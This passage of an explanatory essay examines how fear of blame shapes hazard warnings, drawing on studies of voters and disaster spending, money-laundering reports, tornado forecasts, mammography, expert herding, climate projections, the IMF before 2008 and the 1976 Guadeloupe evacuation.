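Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that US voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They compared presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparation included flood control and training for emergency crews.

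If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparation brought no measurable gain in votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparation prevented, on average, more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

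Healy and Malhotra found that voters give a president no credit for preventing a flood, which weakens the political incentive to prepare even if voters forgive floods. Their results do not show that voters punish misses. Damage itself had no statistically reliable effect on the vote, though the estimated loss for the president's party roughly doubled when they counted only the final year before the election.

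Voters may also have been responding to money they received personally. They rewarded relief spending when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for collective help such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparation spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward preparation spending that was paid directly to them.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also said how likely they would be to re-elect imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Increasing prevention spending gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as increasing relief spending.

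Survey respondents can easily say they favour prevention, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums. Voters approved nine of the eleven devoted to disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums in general. This supports the survey only weakly, because the sample is small and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

Both studies can be right if voters reward what they notice. The survey described prevention and relief equally clearly, but in real life relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a new floodgate may get no coverage. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Officials act on the blame and credit they expect, so this mistake could discourage prevention as much as real indifference among voters would.

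### When the false alarm drew the blame

On 26 January 2015, the National Weather Service (NWS) was forecasting 20 to 30 inches of snow for New York City. The state closed the subway overnight, for the first time because of snow, and banned most traffic from the city's roads. The storm then passed slightly further east than expected, and Central Park got just under 10 inches. The warning was broadly right for parts of Long Island and New England, which got about two feet.

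The city's experience dominated the reaction. Among the headlines Lerch and colleagues list is NBC's "National Weather Service head takes blame for forecast failures". An NWS forecaster in New Jersey apologised on Twitter. The head of the service kept his job, so the penalty was mostly embarrassment.

The director of the US Center for Disease Control, David Sencer, fared worse. In February 1976 a young soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and laboratories identified a swine flu virus that resembled the presumed cause of the 1918 pandemic. Sencer urged the government to vaccinate the whole population. He argued in a memo that it was better to risk a false alarm, because the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

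Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government suspended the campaign in December. Sencer lost his post early the following year.

The false alarm was probably not the only reason Sencer lost his job. The campaign also injured people and wasted money, and a new president had just taken office, which is when senior officials are often replaced. Whether Sencer was right to recommend vaccination depends on how likely a pandemic looked in March 1976 and what anyone then knew about the vaccine's risks, not on whether a pandemic came. But his case does show that officials who risk a false alarm can put their own jobs at risk too.

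### What decides which error people blame

In these cases, blame seems to depend more on how visible the losses are than on the type of error. Most false alarms do a little harm to many people, while a miss usually concentrates the harm on people whom reporters can interview. The New York forecast and the vaccination campaign reversed this pattern, because the forecast shut down a city and the campaign left identifiable patients paralysed. Visible precautions can also earn credit. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security, which passengers see every time they fly and on which the US government spent heavily after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

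Whether people can name someone responsible also matters. Sencer had signed the recommendation, the head of the NWS spoke for his agency, and Italian prosecutors had particular scientists to charge after the L'Aquila earthquake. The evidence here is thinner, because it comes from a few cases that became famous partly through the people involved. Clear responsibility does not guarantee credit. Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored preparation even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

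Finally, people need to see the harm that a precaution averted. Baron and Hershey tested something similar with a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On the scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 when told that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when told that it would have won. So people do consider what would have happened when someone tells them. But across all the gambles, the result the person got affected the ratings about twice as much as the result they passed up.

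Outside an experiment, people often can't find out whether a warning was needed. Closing the subway doesn't affect a snowstorm, so New Yorkers could see that the closure had been unnecessary. But the response to an epidemic warning can prevent the epidemic. A vaccination campaign that stopped a pandemic at the start could look to most of the public just like a campaign against a pandemic that was never coming. The official who ordered the successful campaign might then be blamed for a false alarm.

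## Does punishing misses produce more warnings, and worse ones?

If fear of blame shapes warnings, people should issue more of them when they are punished more for misses, and fewer when they are punished more for false alarms. This happened in American banking, English child protection and US tornado forecasting. It is much harder to show that the extra warnings were worse.

Warnings can also increase for reasons unrelated to blame. Better radar helps forecasters tell dangerous storms from harmless ones, so they can warn of more tornadoes without issuing more false alarms. If they merely lower their warning threshold, they will also catch more tornadoes, but false alarms will rise too.

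### Money-laundering reports

US banks must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a possible crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which shares them with investigators. Banks can be fined for money laundering they fail to report, but not for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006; final version published 2011) uses a model to show how heavy fines could make the reports useless.

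In the model, a bank first decides whether to pay to check a transfer. If it does, it learns whether the transfer looks suspicious or innocent, though the check is sometimes wrong. It then decides whether to report the transfer, but it cannot indicate in the report how strongly it suspects laundering. Investigators decide how much effort to spend on reported and unreported transfers. If they prove laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine.

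Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that appearances are right 90% of the time. The bank sees 180 suspicious transfers, of which 90 are laundering, and 820 innocent-looking ones, of which 10 are. If it reports only the suspicious ones, half its reports are correct. Investigators do best in this model by matching their effort to the chance of finding something. If they work hard enough to expose half the laundering among reported transfers, they will expose only 1/82 of the laundering among unreported ones. They catch about 45 of the 100 laundering transfers.

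An innocent-looking transfer has a one in 82 chance of being laundering and, if it is, investigators have a one in 82 chance of proving it. The bank can therefore expect a fine for about one in 6,700 such transfers. If filing a report costs $100, staying silent is cheaper as long as the fine is below about $672,000. Above that, the bank reports everything. Investigators then have 1,000 reports, a tenth of them correct, and cannot tell which ones deserve a close look. They catch 10 launderers instead of 45, no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

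A fine can also be too small. If checking a transfer costs $10, the fine must be at least about $25,500 to make checking worthwhile. As fines rise, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall. The investigators read every report rationally and, unlike the villagers in the fable, never lose patience with false alarms, yet they still learn nothing. This is a danger for any system of yes-or-no reports, including the incident reports that some laws require of AI companies.

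The model also implies that fines should be smaller when the crime is more harmful. Investigators search harder for a more harmful crime, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught. If they searched 50% harder, the highest safe fine in the example would drop from $672,000 to about $448,000. Besides lower fines, Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, so false alarms would cost them money. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

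His US evidence fits the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,400 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

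But these are national totals with no comparison group, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the law, the fines and the priorities of investigators at about the same time. Prosecutors may have moved to terrorism cases. The figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would fall if prosecutors brought more serious charges against the same people. Cheaper software could have increased reporting without any change in fines, as the model predicts.

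*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) had a better design. It used Italian records to compare the change in reporting at banks after an inspection with the change at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports as a result, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This counts against the idea that pressure always produces worse warnings. It is compatible with Takáts's model if the Italian banks had previously been reporting too little.

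The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the United States has kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. There were fewer than 700,000 in 2004, though part of the growth came from extending the reporting duty to other businesses. FinCEN's penalties in fiscal 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion.

Estimates of how many reports are useful depend heavily on how usefulness is measured. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, covered 19 banks that filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and its measure leaves out reports that investigators read without contacting the bank.

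The IRS (2026), the US tax authority, reported that nearly 80% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a suspicious activity report. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because it measures the share of investigations that involve reports, not the share of reports that get used. A few thousand investigations could all involve such reports while millions of other reports went unused. A suspect's name can also appear in a report that didn't help the investigation. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a bank filing of any kind, including routine reports of large cash transactions.

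Better figures are scarce because law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether the reports are useful, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would judge banks more on how well their controls work. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* notes that FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described the debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. If the rule eases the pressure on banks, researchers could check whether banks file fewer reports without a matching fall in the investigations that begin with them.

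### English child protection after "Baby P"

Peter Connelly, known at first as "Baby P", was 17 months old when he died in north London in August 2007 after months of abuse. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him. The case became public in November 2008, when a court convicted the men involved, and newspapers campaigned to have the social workers dismissed. The following month the government removed Sharon Shoesmith, who ran the local council's children's services.

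Councils elsewhere began asking family courts to take more children into care. Applications in England rose from about 6,500 in the year to March 2009 to about 8,800 the following year, according to Cafcass, the body that represents children in these courts. The increase was so abrupt that people called it the "Baby P effect".

Part of the rise may have been a rebound. In spring 2008 the government had introduced a new court procedure and raised the fee for a care application from £150 to several thousand pounds. Applications then fell, which made the later rise look steeper. Applications also kept growing for years afterwards, so one scandal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But neither the fee nor the procedure explains why applications jumped in the weeks after the trial.

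Cafcass asked its guardians, the social workers who represent children in court, about applications from those first weeks. The guardians generally considered the applications justified, and thought some councils should have acted sooner. If they were right, councils had been warning too little before the scandal, and the pressure partly corrected that.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the guardians were working in the same fearful climate as the councils, and nobody could see what would have happened to the children if they had stayed at home. Second, judging applications as a whole reveals little about the extra ones, which councils would not have made a year earlier. Suppose 95% of the original 6,500 applications were warranted, but only 80% of the 2,300 extra ones. The overall share would fall only to 91%, and a small survey could easily miss the difference. Researchers would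 need to identify the borderline families and compare how their children fared under stricter and more lenient councils.

### Mammography in two countries

American radiologists can be sued for missing a breast cancer, and many doctors suspect that this leads radiologists to call back too many healthy women for further tests. *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2003) examined 5.5 million mammograms from 1996 to 1999. The table shows the results for women aged 50–54 at their first screening.

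| Programme | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 screenings |
|---|---|---|
| US, network of screening registries | 14.4% | 5.8 |
| US, federal programme for low-income women | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| UK, national screening programme | 7.6% | 6.3 |

The first American group had about 25 recalls for each cancer found, compared with 12 in the UK. At least part of this gap probably came from how well each system distinguished cancers from harmless shadows, or from differences between the women screened, rather than from fear of missing cancers. If the two countries' radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds for recall, the Americans should have found more cancers among similar women, but they did not.

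British and US screening programmes differed in ways likely to affect accuracy. British screening radiologists had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while the US minimum was 960 over two years. Many British centres had two people read each image, and the national programme set and monitored limits on recall rates. Those limits also put pressure on radiologists to avoid false alarms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of American lawsuits.

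Elmore and colleagues (2005), in *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?*, tested the lawsuit explanation more directly by comparing radiologists within the United States. More than half said that worry about malpractice had led them to recommend more biopsies. Yet neither the radiologists' experience of lawsuits nor their fear of them had a statistically significant relationship with their recall rates. All of them worked under American law, so a general fear of lawsuits could still have raised everyone's recall rate. But the study gives reason to doubt that people's own accounts of defensive behaviour measure it accurately.

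### When forecasters came under pressure to raise fewer false alarms

Tornado forecasters faced the opposite pressure. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) analysed the US weather service's warnings from 1986 to 2016. It sorted each tornado by whether the service had issued a warning before it formed, while it was on the ground, or never.

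| Year | Warning before the tornado | Warning during it | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Tornado detection improved for two decades, then dropped abruptly starting in 2012. False alarms became a smaller share of warnings at the same time. Among tornadoes that got an advance warning, the average notice fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

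Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to separate skill from caution. In this model, each storm gives forecasters some evidence for a tornado, and they warn when the evidence passes a threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to give more evidence than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. Better radar reduces the overlap, so detection can rise without more false alarms. A higher threshold leaves the overlap unchanged and reduces both detections and false alarms.

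The overlap shrank in the early 1990s, probably because of a new national radar network. It stayed about the same in the late 1990s, while forecasters seem to have lowered their threshold. Brooks had proposed this in 2004, but only as a possible interpretation, as Glahn (2005) notes in a published comment. In 2012 forecasters seem to have raised their threshold while keeping much the same skill.

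For every 100 tornadoes, the number with advance warning fell from about 66 to 53. If a tenth of the storms under consideration produce a tornado, as Brooks and Correia assume, the model implies that false alarms per 100 tornadoes fell from roughly 200 to 120. That is about six false alarms avoided for each additional tornado without advance warning. Other plausible assumptions give between four and seven. The higher threshold would have been better for the public if a miss did less harm than about six false alarms, but Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated those harms. The drop in detection was concentrated among weak tornadoes, which do less damage.

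Brooks and Correia attribute the shift to calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. They infer this from the timing and the pattern, and do not cite an order to forecasters. The service also cut the usual length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes, which would reduce detection even at the same threshold, because a tornado late in the storm could form after the warning expired. Brooks and Correia consider this the less important cause, but they do not measure how much each contributed.

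Torres (2018), in *How Close Is The National Weather Service To 1-Hour Tornado Warnings?*, concluded from the falling detection rate and shorter notice that forecasting skill had not improved. That is compatible with a higher threshold for issuing warnings. A loss of skill alone would not explain why false alarms also fell. Nor would quieter weather, since forecasters usually raise more false alarms in years with few large outbreaks. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not attracted the same complaints, hardly changed in 2012. Like the uninspected Italian banks, these warnings provide a comparison group, which Takáts's US totals lack.

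False alarms can lead to deaths if people stop taking shelter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US areas with different false-alarm rates from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences on casualties, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways they could not measure. They also estimated that false alarms and the length of notice had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false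 alarms.

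## When does fear of blame lead experts to stay silent?

Banks, councils and weather services changed their warnings under pressure from outsiders, but experts can also hold back warnings because they depend on the good opinion of colleagues and employers. When nearly everyone thinks there is no danger, an expert who sees signs of it and speaks up risks being the only one who is wrong. Economists call it *reputational herding* when people follow others' judgements to protect their own reputations. But concern for reputation can also make experts bolder, depending on how their audience rewards them.

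### Wrong together or wrong alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model to show that managers who care about their reputations in the job market may rationally copy each other's investments and ignore important information of their own. The same reasoning applies to experts deciding whether to warn.

Suppose two experts look for signs of a danger that everyone considers as likely as not. Each expert is equally likely to be able or ordinary, and neither knows which she is. Able experts read the signs correctly 80% of the time, and two able experts always read them the same way. An ordinary expert's reading is random, so it is correct 50% of the time.

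The first expert sees nothing alarming and says so. The second sees a sign of danger. The two readings cancel out, so she still puts the chance of danger at 50%. But she also cares what employers will think of her once the truth is known. If they take both experts at their word, this is the chance they will give that she is able:

| What the second expert says | If the danger is real | If it is not | Average |
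|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger", alone | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| "No danger", like the first expert | 46% | 65% | 56% |

If she is wrong alone, her reputation falls from 50% to 13%. If both experts are wrong, hers falls only to 46%, because the evidence may have been misleading, and able experts make the same mistake when it is. Even being right alone gains her little, since any disagreement means that at least one of the two is ordinary. She therefore says "no danger". Employers who understand her incentive will learn nothing from her agreement and will leave her reputation at 50%, but that is better than the 33% she can expect if she speaks up. She would not warn the shepherd boy's village of a danger she considers 50% likely, even though the village wanted a warning at 10%.

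The model can produce warnings as easily as silence. If the first expert had announced a danger, a second expert who saw nothing would have repeated the warning for the same reason.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that experts can herd even when able experts make their mistakes independently. Their paper was a comment on Scharfstein and Stein, who believed that herding required able experts to share some of their mistakes. Suppose everyone initially puts the chance of danger at 40%. If the first expert reports no danger and the second sees a sign of it, their readings again cancel out and leave the chance at 40%. The second expert looks most able if she says whatever is more likely to prove true, which is "no danger". Her reputation averages 48% if she agrees with the first expert and 42% if she warns. If the initial chance were below 35%, even the first expert would ignore a sign of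 danger, because harm would still be less likely than not. An audience that judges experts only by whether they were right therefore creates the same problem as the 50% rule for earthquake alerts, and experts say too little about rare dangers.

Experts who know they are good have less reason to follow the others. In the example with shared mistakes, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that the second expert would report the danger if she privately thought the chance that she was good was above two in three. Some weaker experts would then also contradict the first expert to look confident.

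A laboratory experiment partly supports the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had some participants report on an uncertain event while others judged how well informed the reporters were. The reports were more truthful when the event was more uncertain and when the judges expected honesty. If experts behave the same way, they will be most tempted to hide a sign of danger when everybody already feels safe.

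### The rewards of being right alone

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modeled forecasters whose employers value publicity as well as accuracy. In their model, the forecasters who name the correct figure share the publicity equally.

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that the chance of a recession is 10%, and they care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who turn out to be right. If they all predict growth, each has a 90% chance of getting 1/100 of the publicity, or 0.9% of it on average. A forecaster who alone predicts a recession has a 10% chance of getting all of it. Others will follow until ten forecasters predict a recession and 90 predict growth, so they appear to disagree even though they all hold the same belief.

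Business newspapers and newsletters encourage bold forecasts by praising the most accurate forecaster and saying little about the worst. Laster and colleagues suggest that sparing the losers keeps firms willing to take part. It also lets a bold forecaster win credit without risking much blame.

The model was tested on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. But the type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation. Most firms would have been more accurate if they had copied the average forecast, and only one of the 38 with long records beat it over the whole period.

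Laster and colleagues grouped forecasters by employer, not by reputation, although their study is sometimes summarised as showing that forecasters with little reputation to lose make bolder claims. Evidence on experience, which is at least related to reputation, points the other way. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) cites research finding that older economic forecasters stray further from the average and that older fund managers follow bolder strategies. In *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), a theoretical model of fund managers, those with good reputations gather their own information while those with poor ones copy. Established experts may therefore be freer to warn than beginners.

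A bold forecast can also be a reassuring one, as when most experts are alarmed and one predicts that nothing will happen. In the growth forecasts, the independent forecasters' optimistic and pessimistic departures from the average roughly cancelled out.

Ottaviani and Sørensen model both pressures together. Suppose past floods suggest that a river will crest at 2 metres, a forecaster's own measurements suggest 4 metres, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3 metres. If she wants to look well informed and her audience takes her at her word, she will say 2.5 metres, because her measurements are probably too high and she wants people to think they were more accurate. If she is competing against many others for a single prize, she will say about 3.2 metres, because fewer rivals will forecast that height and she would share the prize with fewer people if she won.

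If the audience knows that the expert wants to look well informed, it can correct for this, but then she has no honest way to convey an exact figure. She may say only that the flood will be higher or lower than usual. She would report her estimate of 3 metres if the audience committed in advance to judging her only by the size of her error.

Studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts have found more exaggeration than herding, which fits the contest model, but the motive is less certain. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that people who are not professional forecasters also revise their forecasts too much, even though they have no professional reputation at stake. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers another explanation, that forecasters may skew their forecasts because errors in one direction hurt them more.

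### Reticence in climate science

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that excessive caution was keeping his colleagues from telling the public how far the sea might rise. He suggested that it could rise by 5 metres this century as ice sheets broke up, and considered this a far better estimate than one based on a linear response. Other researchers, writing on the climate science blog RealClimate (2008), agreed that very fast rises deserved attention but objected to presenting an untested hypothesis as a supported theory.

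Hansen thought that scientists were penalised for raising the alarm. In *Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise* (2007), he recalls that after he published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. In *Dangerous Reticence* (2016), he describes withdrawing a later paper from a leading journal because a member of its editorial board objected to the word "dangerous" as a value judgement. The first is a penalty for warning, but the second is a dispute about the proper language of science. Both are Hansen's own accounts, and he kept warning, so we would need to hear from scientists who kept quiet to learn whether fear of blame silenced them.

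Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, proposed that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies comparing past predictions with what then happened and concluded that scientists had underestimated some important effects of warming, especially in the physical science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Brysse and colleagues also discussed predictions about Arctic ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

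Pieuvre, a French-language science news site, describes two of the comparisons behind this argument. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr found that sea levels had risen more than predicted in two of the three previous IPCC reports. A 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies found several effects that scientists had underestimated and none that they had overestimated.

Temperature projections are a counterexample. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver notes that the world warmed less after 1990 than the lowest projection in the IPCC's first report. The panel lowered its projections in 1995, and later temperatures fell within the new range. The IPCC therefore overestimated warming at first but underestimated sea level rise, which does not suggest a general habit of understatement. These comparisons all end by the early 2010s, so they do not show whether newer projections are too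 cautious.

A writer on RealClimate (2019) was not convinced by Hansen or by Brysse and colleagues, and thought their examples showed that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. That preference could produce low projections without any fear of blame. If nobody can yet calculate how fast an ice sheet will slide into the sea, the projection may leave that process out, which in effect treats it as zero. One missing process can also lower several projections at once, so a run of underestimates is weaker evidence of a common habit than it seems. The writer added that the idea of reticence suits people who want to dismiss any scientist who doubts the disaster scenario they favour.

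Brysse and colleagues listed scientific ideals such as restraint, scepticism and moderation among the possible causes of the pattern, and did not attribute it mainly to punishment. They also noted that climate sceptics had spent two decades accusing climate scientists of alarmism, which might well make a false alarm seem worse than a miss. But scientists who sincerely value restraint could produce the same low projections even if nobody criticised them.

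Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same scientists for an anonymous estimate and a signed one. The anonymous estimates should be higher if fear of blame lowers projections, and about the same as the signed ones if a missing process is the cause.

### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of financial risks, but it failed to do so before the 2008 crisis. In the summer of 2008, its management was still confident that the United States had "avoided a hard landing", according to a press report reproduced in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011).

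The quotation comes from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), which blamed groupthink, a widespread belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely, and methods that gave too little attention to financial markets. It also found that staff were reluctant to contradict the fund's most powerful members, and that some worried about their careers if they strongly opposed the prevailing view. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, who ran the fund, called its failure to give a clear and early warning a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem*.

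Fear of blame silenced staff who doubted that American banks were safe, whereas groupthink left others sincerely believing the banks were safe, with no warning to suppress. The evaluation found both problems, but its list of causes doesn't show how many warnings the fund would have issued if staff hadn't worried about their careers. The evaluation was also done in hindsight, which makes it easier to see warning signs in old data and to remember having had doubts.

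VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* reports that the fund's opinions about the American economy closely matched those of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, even when strains in the housing market were visible. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's model, because an economist who repeated the Federal Reserve's view would not be alone if that view proved wrong. But the fund's economists may have assumed that the Federal Reserve knew more about American banks than they did. Early drafts of the fund's reports would be better evidence, because any warnings that senior staff later removed would show that ignorance was not the whole problem.

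The fund also had a legitimate reason for caution. Investors, unlike tornadoes, react to forecasts, so a public warning about a bank can start a run on it. In the fund's official response (2011), staff pointed to new early-warning exercises and promised frank discussion of weaknesses, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". Private warnings reduce the risk of panic, but they leave the decision to governments that may not want to act, and outsiders cannot check afterwards whether the fund gave a warning at all.

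### Conditions that favour warning or silence

The models and cases suggest that four conditions affect whether experts warn or stay silent. The first is who pays for the precaution. An expert has more reason to hold back a warning when their own employer would pay than when strangers would.

The second is whether anyone else is warning. An expert who warns when colleagues see no danger risks being wrong alone. Israeli analysts who saw signs of war in 1973 faced this risk. A large enough reward for being the only one who was right can outweigh it.

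Experts may also work for the party they would be warning about, as researchers inside AI companies do, or depend on it for money, as the IMF does on its largest members. Evidence from economic forecasting is mixed on whether such ties bias experts. Laster and colleagues cite a study in which exchange-rate forecasters leaned towards outcomes that would benefit their employers, but they themselves found no clear pattern of this kind in forecasts of economic growth.

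The last condition is how soon the truth comes out. If a danger is decades away, an expert who warns about it can lose a grant this year, while one who stays silent may retire before anyone asks why. The delay also protects people who exaggerate, so it favours whichever message benefits the expert more now. The effects of delay and of who pays are inferred from the experts' interests, and none of the studies here measured them directly.

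| Condition | Favours warning | Favours silence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the precaution | Strangers | The expert or the expert's employer |
| Whether the expert stands alone | Others are already warning, or being the only one right brings a large reward | Colleagues see no danger, and being wrong alone is costly |
| Whom the expert works for | The people at risk | The party the warning is about |
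| How soon the truth comes out | Soon enough for the expert to face blame for a miss | Long after the expert has paid for an unpopular warning |

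## What have courts done to scientists over hazard warnings?

In 2012 an Italian judge sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over their conduct before an earthquake that killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila. Higher courts later cleared the scientists and convicted only the official, who had told residents there was no danger. False alarms can also lead to court cases. In 1976 the French authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved some 70,000 people away from a volcano for months. The eruption they feared never came, but France's highest administrative court ruled that the evacuation was lawful.

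Many scientists feared that the Italian convictions would lead experts to raise the alarm too often or to stop giving advice. A few incidents are consistent with that fear, but they do not show that warnings increased overall.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière had been shaking for a year when it exploded on 8 July 1976, and about 25,000 people left the area on their own initiative. Steam had caused the explosion, which threw out old, cold rock. Scientists disagreed about whether magma was also rising. If it was, the volcano might behave like Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which killed about 28,000 people when it erupted in 1902.

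Haroun Tazieff, a famous volcanologist who headed a small service in Paris, saw little danger. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) records that he announced in mid-July that the population faced no risk at all, and then left the island. His written report of 23 July (archive of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris, 1976) was more careful. He wrote that everyone had been lucky that month, because people had moved in daylight and good weather and the optimistic forecast had been easy to make. He added that in a longer and stronger eruption, experts would find it much harder to judge the danger and its timing, and that without knowing the timing, an evacuation could last far too long.

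The tremors and explosions grew stronger in August. The authorities evacuated about 73,000 people between 12 and 15 August on the advice of two other scientists. A report of "fresh glass" in the volcano's ash, later found to be wrong, added to the alarm because it implied that new magma was close to the surface.

Officials had a strong reason to prefer a false alarm to a miss. In April the French president had demanded "zero fatality", so even one death could count as a failure, and residents would bear most of the burden of an evacuation. But officials may have ordered the evacuation without thinking about blame. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, point to other reasons for caution, including poor monitoring, limited knowledge of the volcano's past and the memory of other Caribbean eruptions.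 A full evacuation also took three days, so waiting for unmistakable signs of an eruption might have been fatal.

The scientists then fought in public. Tazieff had seen no danger. His main opponent, Claude Allègre, took the possibility of rising magma seriously and directed the institute that housed Tazieff's service. On 6 September, three weeks into the evacuation and before anyone knew who was right, Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish the service. He presented this as part of a reorganisation, so the letter does not prove that he was punishing Tazieff for his views.

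Another colleague, Maurice Mattauer, faced Tazieff in court over a letter. The appeal ruling, *Arrêt Mattauer c/ Tazieff* (1980), records Mattauer's defence that the letter was confidential and within the acceptable limits of scientific controversy. The dispute was about a scientist's reputation, not whether the authorities should have evacuated anyone.

In November the government brought in an international committee. Its members could not rule out rising magma, but they suggested letting people return, and the official return began on 1 December. The volcano had ten more steam explosions by March, including one of the largest of the crisis, but it never erupted magma, and nobody died.

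The evacuation was nonetheless one of the most expensive volcanic crises of the century. Komorowski and colleagues put its cost at 60% of Guadeloupe's "total annual per capita" gross domestic product, an unclear phrase that may refer to the island's whole output. The figure excludes uninsured belongings and livestock. Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, suffered lasting damage, partly because the evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move its banana port to another city.

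### Was the evacuation a mistake?

Komorowski and colleagues describe a later attempt to work out what the evidence had justified. Experts agreed on a model of the volcano and estimated how each kind of observation related to the state of the magma. With the data available on 31 August 1976, the model gave about a 50% chance of no eruption and a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption.

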